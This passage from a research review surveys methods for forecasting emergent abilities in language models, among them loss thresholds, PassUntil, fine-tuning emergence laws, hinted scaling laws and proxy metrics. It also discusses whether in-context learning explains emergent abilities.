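Of the 66 tasks, 57 are the subjects of MMLU, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Small models barely improve on MMLU, which makes low errors easy to achieve. Using each subject's average score from the training runs as the prediction would give an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0. The gain on HellaSwag is more convincing, with an error of 0.5 points for the network and 4.0 for the logistic law.

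About 90% of the improvement over logistic laws came from replacing the formula with a network that takes the run's earlier accuracies as input, and the rest came from the token probabilities. This makes the method useful for deciding whether to continue a run already under way. It is less suited to predicting an emergent ability, because a model that stays at chance for the first fifth of its training gives it only flat accuracies to extrapolate from. Other methods look for early signs of an ability while accuracy is still at chance.

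### Badly tuned small models

Extrapolation also depends on the quality of the small models. Before training, developers choose settings called *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices affect predictions of pretraining loss. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with 268 million.

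With only four combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. A law appeared with 64 combinations, but the estimate was accurate only with 256. Other disputed choices, such as which parameters to count, made little difference.

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger.

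Poor tuning could make a family of models look more emergent than it is. If bad settings lower the small models' scores more than the large models' scores, the large models will score above a forecast based on the small ones, even if well-tuned models would have followed a smooth trend. Nobody has shown that this happened in the published cases, and tuning may affect benchmark scores differently from the loss.

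Lourie and colleagues connect loss with abilities by assuming that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, though they accept that those abilities can be hard to predict. They also warn that extrapolating the loss itself magnifies small errors, and recommend using small experiments mainly to learn which design works better as models grow.

### Models built with new methods

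All these extrapolations assume that the next model resembles the previous ones, but developers keep changing their data, designs and *post-training* (the instruction tuning and other training that follows pretraining). Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how quickly such changes make a forecast out of date.

They used thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should score below. The curve estimates the best score a model could realistically reach with that much compute. They fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. They did this three times, and the last test used models from early 2025.

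On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is loose, because at 96% twice as many models beat the curve as intended. A useless curve drawn at 100% accuracy would also pass, since the share below it can't be more than two points too high. The researchers therefore also used a measure that penalises curves for being too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. They tested only amounts of compute found in both periods, so the result is about change over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

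The curve failed most clearly on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where more of the newer models scored above it than intended. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run to March 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best attainable score rose from 15% to 52%.

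These estimates hold the number of parameters fixed, but not compute. Newer 13-billion-parameter models may have trained on far more text, which would explain part of both increases. Post-training probably explains much of the difference between the two increases. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the best post-trained models with the same compute, but on maths they scored far below them. A forecast based on pretraining compute can therefore work fairly well for a test of knowledge and fail for a test of reasoning.

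Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard and were released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of these models scored below the curves fitted to leaderboard models. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the best scores rose mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. This fits the explanation that newer models of a given size improved partly because they trained on more text.

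Among 13-billion-parameter models, the ability to solve these maths problems went from nearly absent to nearly complete over time. This improvement is not evidence of emergence with scale, because the number of parameters stayed the same. The newer models were built with different methods and data, and the improvement does not show whether a smaller model built the same way would fail.

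## Signs of an ability before the score rises

If all of a developer's models so far score at chance on a task, the developer can forecast a rise only by measuring something else that already differs between them. Researchers have tried pretraining loss, very rare correct answers, scores after extra training, separate scores for easy and hard questions, and scores after supplying part of the solution.

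### A threshold in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on twelve tasks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, all three models followed the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal.

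Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. The other four tasks were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, all stayed close to chance on these four tasks.

Du and colleagues still found a threshold on both exams when they used continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option, like accuracy, rose only once the loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score started improving earlier, but before the threshold it only went from worse than guessing to the level of guessing. On a four-option question, that level is (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option 25%. The early improvement probably came from models becoming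 less overconfident in their guesses.

Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Once the threshold is known, the scaling law for loss gives the model size at which the ability should appear. If a model with N parameters has a loss of L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, it reaches a threshold η at

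N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This calculation magnifies errors. If the threshold is 0.5 above the floor, lowering it by 0.05 multiplies the required size by 1.4 when α is 0.3 and by 2.9 when α is 0.1.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows a task's threshold until some model has crossed it. A model with a loss of 2.3 scores at chance whether the threshold is 2.2 or 1.5, or there is no threshold at all. The shared value of 2.2 suggests that a developer could use one hard task's threshold as an estimate for another's, but the evidence comes from only two kinds of task in two languages. A threshold also applies only to models trained on the same corpus with the same tokenizer, because models that differ in either can have the same loss but different abilities.

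### Rare successes

Small models may already succeed occasionally, but too rarely for a normal test to detect. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering each question correctly has a 99% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test with one attempt per question. An evaluator who collected 10,000 answers to every question would see about one correct answer per question, and about ten for a model that is ten times as likely to answer correctly.

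Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a method called PassUntil. The evaluator keeps sampling the model's answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The evaluator gives up after about 100,000 attempts.

With r = 1, the average of these estimates is too high when successes are rare. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected value of 1/K is about 9 in 10,000, because an occasional early success raises the average a lot. With r = 2, the estimate averages about twice the true rate. The bias shrinks as models improve, which makes the curve look less steep than it is.

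To make forecasts, Hu and colleagues assume that the success rate follows

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. This has the same form as the Apple team's law for accuracy, with model size in place of compute. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the law to those with up to 1.5 billion, and predicted the results of the largest. They fitted either one curve to the whole test or a separate curve to each question, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that the small models never solved.

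| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

These forecasts are good but short-range, since the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next one. That model still failed on more than 99% of attempts at the dates and films tasks, so the experiment ended before any jump in those scores. The results are good evidence that tiny success rates can grow predictably, but the later rise might not follow the same curve.

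Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which a model must follow an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate grew faster than the law predicts, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues prove that splitting a task into many steps does not explain this acceleration. If the success rate on each step follows the law, growth on the whole task slows relative to the law, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that the network contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves faster with size takes over. A curve based on two mechanisms fits the data better, but it also has more adjustable constants, and they describe their check of this idea as superficial.

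PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and Word in Context. With four options, a random guess is right one time in four, which hides any rare success that comes from ability.

### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to make weak models show some of the ability. They fine-tuned models on examples of a task and found that accuracy then rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models. More examples moved the threshold further. They describe the movement with what they call an emergence law:

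E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. A model with pretraining loss L then scores

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0)

which is flat until the loss falls below E and a straight line after that. Snell and colleagues fit all the constants together, using many fine-tuned copies of small models. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

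With invented constants of k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.8, and natural logarithms, the law gives these thresholds:

| Number of examples | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 5, in the prompt only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss at which accuracy starts to rise | 2.72 | 2.49 | 2.26 | 1.96 |

A model with a loss of 2.4 would perform at chance when prompted or fine-tuned on 100 examples, but would beat chance when fine-tuned on 1,000. A forecaster can measure the first three thresholds with small models and extrapolate to the last one.

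Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the law to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true thresholds. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. As in the work by Du and colleagues, the jump on MMLU still appeared under a continuous metric, so the scoring rule alone did not cause the jump that the method predicted.

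They then removed the later versions of the small model to see how early a forecast could succeed. In the earliest successful forecast on MMLU, the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K result may be partly luck, because a forecast made with somewhat more compute failed even though one made with less had succeeded. The researchers also compared possible forms of the law on the same four benchmarks, which may make its accuracy look slightly better than it would be on a new task.

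Nobody knows why the threshold moves. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. If the answer differs between tasks, the same extrapolation may work on one task and fail on another. Researchers also fine-tune models to correct for differences in how well earlier training prepared them for a test.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

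A flat average can also hide opposite trends. The invented scores below are for a test of four-option questions, half easy and half hard.

| Questions | Small model | Medium | Large | Very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy half | 40% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Hard half | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Whole test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 55% |

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) report similar patterns on six multiple-choice tasks, using 56 models from many families. They scored each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gave to the listed options. As scale increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The score on the whole test began to climb at about the scale where scores on easy questions began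 their second rise.

Their explanation for the hard questions is that a partly capable model picks a distractor. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models assigned an average probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to the option that would be correct without the negation. On a question like this, a model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the "doesn't" will do worse than one that guesses.

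The way Wu and Lo sort the questions may also produce part of the pattern. They rank questions by the results of small models, then plot the scores of those same models. If the models share a bias, such as towards option C, questions with C as the answer will look easy and the rest will look hard. The scores of the two groups will move apart as the bias grows stronger and back together as it fades, even if the models learn nothing about the subject. However, the same sorting produced no such pattern on three tasks where scores improve steadily, including HellaSwag, which is some evidence against this explanation.

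Wu and Lo use the two trends to make forecasts, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Find the amount of compute at which accuracy jumps, and keep only the models below it.
2. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, according to those models' results.
3. Fit one curve to the scores on easy questions and another to those on hard questions, and extend both to larger models.
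4. Average the two curves, and convert the result to accuracy using the relationship seen in the smaller models.

This method predicted a rise in MMLU scores that an ordinary S-shaped curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but did not capture how quickly scores accelerated.

However, the method relies on already knowing the larger models' results. In the first step, Wu and Lo used those models' scores to choose the cut-off, which was about 3 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU. In the third step, they chose a parabola for the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy ones based on the shapes of the full curves. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and level off will always turn upward eventually, so part of the predicted rise comes from the choice of curve. Some higher-degree polynomials gave poor forecasts, as did the fifth-degree curve when the MMLU cut-off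 was lower.

The method also needs a continuous score that separates easy questions from hard ones. Wu and Lo did not find a suitable one for tasks with written answers. On a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance barely distinguished the easy and hard questions and was a poor guide to exact-match accuracy.

### How closely a model follows an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a fairly high probability to each step of a written solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure this by giving the model an expert's solution and recording its predictions for each next token. One statistic is whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable ones. They combine ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare words more weight, to get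 80 *proxy metrics*. The measurement takes little compute because the model generates no text.

The team first ranked 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks with a combination of proxy metrics, which they chose using four benchmarks and tested on two others. The rank correlation with actual accuracy averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a second test, they used models with as few as 4 million parameters to predict which of 25 training corpora would produce better models with 1 billion parameters. The best metric ordered more than 85% of the pairs of corpora correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' training compute. Ranking the corpora by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

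Ranking models is easier than forecasting when an ability will appear. To test forecasting, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Across ten benchmarks, forecasts from the proxy metric had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy metric was the best of the three on only five benchmarks, including MMLU, where its error was 0.1 points.

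These forecasts relate the proxy metric to accuracy early in training, so they have little data to fit if accuracy has not yet changed. On the harder reasoning benchmarks, the team extrapolated only the proxy metric. It followed a smooth curve over a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of its range. A developer could therefore forecast how closely a model will follow an expert's solution and still not know when the model will write a correct solution of its own.

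### Giving small models hints

The most ambitious forecasts so far come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a benchmark easier by a controllable amount, so that even weak models score above zero. They do this in three ways:

- *truncation* puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt;
- *masking* shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden;
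- *logit mixing* adds a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to those of the model under test.

The solutions in the prompt leave out the final answer. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, H, and larger models generally stay ahead of smaller ones. The team fits one formula to all the models and hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, a + (b − a) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, F is a floor, and a and b are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

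The formula assumes that hints substitute for compute at a constant rate. With invented values of 2 for β₁ and 6 for β₂, half a solution adds 3 to the sum inside σ, the same as a 32-fold increase in compute. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs and given half the solution would then score the same as one trained with 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and given no help. Testing a small model with hints therefore provides information about a part of the curve that the model cannot reach without them.

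The main test used Delphi, a family of base models made for studying scaling. Logit mixing used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

Chance differences between training runs greatly affected the error. The average error was 3.3 points when the team averaged several runs at most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only one run per size.

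Most model families have no suitable stronger model to mix in, so the team also averaged forecasts from truncation and masking. They tested these forecasts on Delphi and on instruction-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, using GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and part of Humanity's Last Exam. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws. In one case, an ordinary law fitted to two Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was 3 points off.

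A hint is useful for forecasting only if its effect depends on the model's own ability. Van Adrichem and colleagues demonstrate this with a procedure that replaces the model's answer with the correct one some of the time. If it replaces half the answers, every model that would otherwise score zero scores 50%, so the new scores don't show which model is closer to succeeding. A partial solution, by contrast, helps a nearly capable model more than one that is far from solving the task.

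They also point out that PassUntil and fine-tuning share the same logic. In both, the forecaster varies something besides the model, such as the number of attempts or fine-tuning examples, and extrapolates back to the ordinary test. When they used repeated attempts instead of hints, the forecasts were better than those from an ordinary scaling law but worse than those made with hints. When they used only the small models to predict accuracy from the loss on correct solutions, the predictions were off by 16 to 24 points, because those models' near-zero accuracies gave no information about how loss translates into success.

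Berti and colleagues describe a related approach, in which researchers look for different, easier tasks whose scores correlate with a later emergent ability. The researchers found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not completely unpredictable.

### Abilities not already known to emerge

Almost all of these tests used abilities that some larger model already had. This lets researchers check a forecast, but it also means a method could do well by always predicting a rise. Of the 210 BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues classified, 45 were flat for every model. A forecaster in 2022 would have needed to know which of those would rise in the next model.

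None of the tests measures false alarms well. Wu and Lo's comparison tasks were ones on which scores improve steadily rather than stay at chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded families in which every model scored zero from their main comparison because they considered such forecasts trivial. But a forecast of zero would help a developer who doesn't yet know the result judge whether the next model will be dangerous.

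Only Snell and colleagues forecast an ability that no model in the family yet had. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning moved the threshold as it had on the easier benchmarks, and the emergence law implied that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. Models from other families can't test the forecast, because it applies only to models trained on the same data in the same way.

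## Whether in-context learning explains emergent abilities

Fine-tuning, hints and repeated attempts can get correct answers from models that score at chance on the ordinary test. A model's score therefore depends on how the evaluator presents the task as well as on what the model has learned. Some researchers argue that most emergent abilities are a single ability, in-context learning, which becomes stronger as models grow.

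### The argument

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give a simple example of in-context learning. They showed the base version of Llama 3 70B two sums whose answers were one too high, 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, and then asked for 8 + 3. The model answered 12. It had learned the altered rule from the two examples, with no change to its parameters.

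The argument has four steps.

1. Researchers found most emergent abilities in base models with worked examples in the prompt, or in instruction-tuned models.
2. Without examples or instruction tuning, even large models score close to chance on the same tasks.
3. Instruction tuning adds no fundamentally new abilities. It lets a model infer the task from an instruction, using the same capacity that it would use to infer the task from examples.
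4. What grows with scale is therefore in-context learning. A new ability seems to emerge when this one capacity becomes strong enough to handle another task.

The best-known evidence that scores stay near chance without examples in the prompt is a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues. According to Berti and colleagues, it covered 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). On all but two tasks, the models did only slightly better than guessing when given no examples. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of language rules. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential for emergent abilities that involve more than memory or grammar, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

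Results on Word in Context fit well with the argument that in-context learning explains emergent abilities. Megatron-Turing NLG clearly beat chance only when given several examples, and the far smaller BERT-Large did even better after fine-tuning. The models that failed may have known enough about word meanings but been unable to work out the task from a prompt.

The two exceptions show that the conclusion depends partly on what counts as reasoning. If researchers treat success without examples as a sign that a task needs only memory or grammar, no result could count against the argument.

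Some emergent abilities appear without in-context learning. The scratchpad method, which Wei and colleagues include in their catalogue, uses fine-tuning. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, the weakest models still scored at chance after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches the task by changing the model's parameters, so a weak ability to learn from the prompt cannot fully explain those failures.

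### Failure without examples

A model that fails without examples may lack the ability, or the prompt may not make the task clear. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) report scores that help separate these possibilities. They tested the base version of Llama 2 13B with and without examples, and the instruction-tuned version without examples.

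| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 33% | 36.9% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Logical deduction | 20% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 26.6% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 50% | 51.5% | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 33% | 33.9% | 37.0% | 80.7% |

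Examples made a much larger difference on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than on any task in the table. The base model scored 0.7% without examples and 58.2% with them. A few solved problems could hardly have taught it arithmetic, so most of the higher score must come from pretraining. The examples probably showed it what sort of answer to write.

Without examples, the base model scored only 34.2% on COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect. Random guessing would score about 50%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result. The same is true of GPT-3's score of zero on Word in Context.

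Base models usually fail tests when they are given no examples, but this is poor evidence that they lack the ability. If a model could already do much of the maths, in-context learning gave it access to that ability but does not explain how the ability grew.

### What examples can supply

Examples in a prompt can show a model which of its existing abilities to use, or they can teach it something new.

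Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, cite two earlier studies of how models use the examples in a prompt. In the first, models often classified text correctly even when the examples had randomly shuffled labels. Such examples cannot teach the correct labelling, but they still show the kind of text to expect and the possible answers. In the second, small models relied heavily on the ordinary meaning of the labels, while large ones could also learn from labels with no relation to the task. The large models had to learn what those labels meant from the prompt, which supports the idea that in-context learning itself improves with scale.

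A prompt can also teach a model a new fact. Bonial and colleagues describe an experiment with invented expressions, such as "winking at pringles", which meant indulging in frivolity. Given a single definition, models could interpret new sentences that used the phrase.

For a test like MMLU, though, the prompt supplies very little of what the model needs. Five solved law questions can show that the answer should be a letter from A to D, but they rarely contain the law needed to answer a sixth. If a larger model answers that question correctly and a smaller one does not, the larger model may be better at using the examples, or it may know more law. MMLU accuracy alone does not show which explanation is right.

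### Losing in-context learning while learning Basque

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) further trained Llama 2, whose original training data contained almost no Basque, on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens. They trained one version only on Basque and the other on a mixture with 20% English.

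They tested both versions on four sets of multiple-choice questions in Basque, with worked examples in the prompt. They also wrote Copain, a test of in-context learning that needs no knowledge of any particular language. Each Copain prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from that list. The model has to work out the rule, such as "choose the largest number", and apply it to a new list. The test has seven rules and 1,050 questions.

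| Model | Basque perplexity | Basque questions | Copain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| 7B, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| 7B, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, original | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| 13B, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| 13B, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

Random guessing would score about 26% on the Basque questions. The two 7B versions predicted Basque text almost equally well, but the one also trained on English scored 5.3 points higher on the questions. For the 13B model the gap was 7.3 points, even though the Basque-only version predicted Basque text slightly better, as measured by perplexity. Better prediction of Basque therefore cannot explain the advantage of adding English.

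The versions differed sharply on Copain. The 7B model trained only on Basque scored below the 31% or so that picking an item from each list at random would earn. It often failed to follow even the basic pattern of answering with a listed item.

In the Basque-only 7B model, Copain accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and then partly recovered. Accuracy on the Basque questions differed clearly between the two versions only later, when the version trained with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The Basque-only version never made this jump. The jump resembles an emergent ability, although it occurred during training rather than across model sizes.

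Elhady and colleagues suggest that the abrupt switch to Basque changed the parameters too much. After 100 steps, the Basque-only model had moved seven times as far from its starting parameters as the other one had. Two remedies support this explanation:

- including English only in the first 10% of training gave the 7B model 35.1% on the Basque questions and 42.9% on Copain;
- training without English, but repeatedly averaging the new parameters with earlier ones to slow the change, gave 34.9% and 42.7%.

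These results are good evidence that a model can learn a language and still fail tests in it because it has lost in-context learning. They also show again that models trained on different data can have similar losses but different abilities.

However, preserving in-context learning was not enough for a good score on the Basque questions. In another experiment, the team trained the 7B model on Basque with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a smaller set of added ones. The model kept a Copain accuracy of 39.6% and reached a perplexity of 3.68, close to that of the ordinary Basque-only model, but scored only 28.0% on the Basque questions.

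The results in Indonesian also weaken the link. Training on a mixture of Indonesian and English lowered the 7B model's Copain accuracy from 44.7% to 30.8%, about the level of random guessing, but its score on Indonesian questions rose from 26.7% to 30.8%. The large parameter changes may have damaged several abilities at once, only one of which Copain measures.

Differences between the original models, before any extra training, are even harder to attribute to in-context learning. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly lower than Llama 2 7B on Copain, 41.3% against 44.7%, but 15 points higher on the Basque questions. The newer model probably knew more Basque. It also kept its ability to learn in context when trained on Basque alone, and adding English to that training made a difference of less than one point.

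### Whether instruction tuning uses the same capacity

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which can do many tasks without examples in the prompt. The argument that in-context learning explains emergent abilities applies to these models only if instruction tuning and prompt examples draw on the same capacity.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested whether in-context learning explains emergent abilities by instruction-tuning 90 models, based on Llama 2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B. Their full tuning mixture contained 37 tasks. Across the test tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of base models given examples in their prompts. On tasks unlike those in the tuning data, such as SocialIQA and logical deduction, the tuned models and the base models with examples scored about equally well. Neither could do the task of tracking shuffled objects.

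The individual scores are more informative than the correlation. Guessing gives a score of 14% on one task and 50% on another, so the raw scores of two models that only guessed would also correlate strongly. Two models built from the same base would also probably do well and badly on the same tasks, even if they used different mechanisms.

On some tasks, tuned models also scored well above base models given examples. The tuned 13B model scored 80.7% on SNLI, which was in the tuning data, compared with 37.0% for the base model with examples. On QNLI, the tuned model scored 61.7% while the base model stayed at chance. The tuning data did not include QNLI but did include similar tasks. The two methods therefore share the same limits only on tasks unlike the tuning data.

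Another of their experiments tests whether tuning lets a model supply its own context. The team trained some models to write two examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's score from 0.7% to 52.0%, not far below its score with genuine examples. The tuned model had evidently learned the task well enough to write useful examples. On SNLI, though, the base model scored only 35.9% with the examples, while the model that wrote them scored 87.3%, so most of what that model had learned about SNLI from tuning was not in the examples.

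Much of the evidence for the in-context learning account comes from overlapping research teams. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych all worked on the study by Lu and colleagues, and Tayyar Madabushi also co-wrote the papers by Bonial and Niu. This overlap makes a separate team's examination of the models' internals especially useful.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared what happens inside a model when it receives examples and when it receives an instruction. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each type of prompt, they proceeded as follows:

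1. They recorded the average output of every attention head when the model did the task correctly.
2. They gave the model an uninformative prompt, such as examples with shuffled answers, and replaced one head's output with the recorded one.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, and selected the 20 heads with the largest effect.
4. They added together the recorded outputs of those heads to make a *function vector*, which can cause the model to do the task when someone inserts it during another prompt.

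Examples and instructions mostly led to different attention heads. The 20 heads found with examples and the 20 found with instructions had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is more than coincidence and the two mechanisms are partly shared.

Instruction tuning and the later stages of post-training hardly changed the attention heads involved in learning from examples. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training instead gives the model another way to infer the task. Inserting the vectors for both kinds of prompt usually worked better than inserting either alone. For some models, though, inserting the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

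Another result favours the view that tuning reveals existing abilities. The team took function vectors for instructions from post-trained models and inserted them into the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level the vectors produced in the post-trained versions. These base models could do the tasks without post-training once the vectors indicated which task to do. The two Llama 3.2 models, however, improved little or got slightly worse.

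The tasks were simple and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for long reasoning problems. Davidson and colleagues also point out that another method might find a common representation that theirs missed. For the tasks they studied, it is more accurate to say that examples and instructions give access to many of the same abilities than to say that they use the same mechanism.

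### Copying and rule-following

In-context learning might be a form of memorisation, in which the examples in a prompt lead a model to recall similar text from its training data. At the other extreme, the model might have learned a general rule that works on any input. Niu and colleagues designed six tasks to test these possibilities.

Four of the tasks use random words or tokens, so the training data almost certainly did not contain the test sequences. In the simplest, the prompt contains a random sequence, then some unrelated tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and the model has to supply the next token. A harder version inserts different random tokens into each copy of the sequence. In the third task, the model sees lists of words and has to copy the word in a particular position. In the fourth, it has to label a list according to which of several words the list contains.

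The other two tasks also require knowledge from training. One is translating common words between languages, and the other is naming a country's capital after being told in the prompt that two countries swapped capitals.

The team tested the Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. The table shows some results for tasks with random words or tokens.

| Task | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 12B |
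| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue a repeated sequence of ten tokens | 4.8% | 51.8% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| The same, with ten extra tokens in each copy | 0.2% | 8.7% | 45.2% | 61.9% | 70.7% |
| Copy the last of four words | 0.0% | 16.2% | 62.6% | 78.9% | 90.1% |
| Copy the second of four words | 0.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 21.5% | 22.4% |

The models copied random sequences almost perfectly, which rules out pure memorisation. But they did not follow a fully general rule either. "Copy the second word" is as simple a rule as "copy the last word", yet the largest Pythia model did no better on it than random choice among the four words. Llama 3.1 8B had the same weakness, copying the last word correctly 99.1% of the time and the second word 40.0% of the time.

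Copying was also less accurate with rarer tokens. The team had no direct data on token frequency, so they used each token's position in the tokenizer's list as a rough measure, because common tokens tend to come first. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76. Frequency may not be the only cause, since every model did better on ordinary whole words than on tokens from any part of the list, including the part with the most common tokens.

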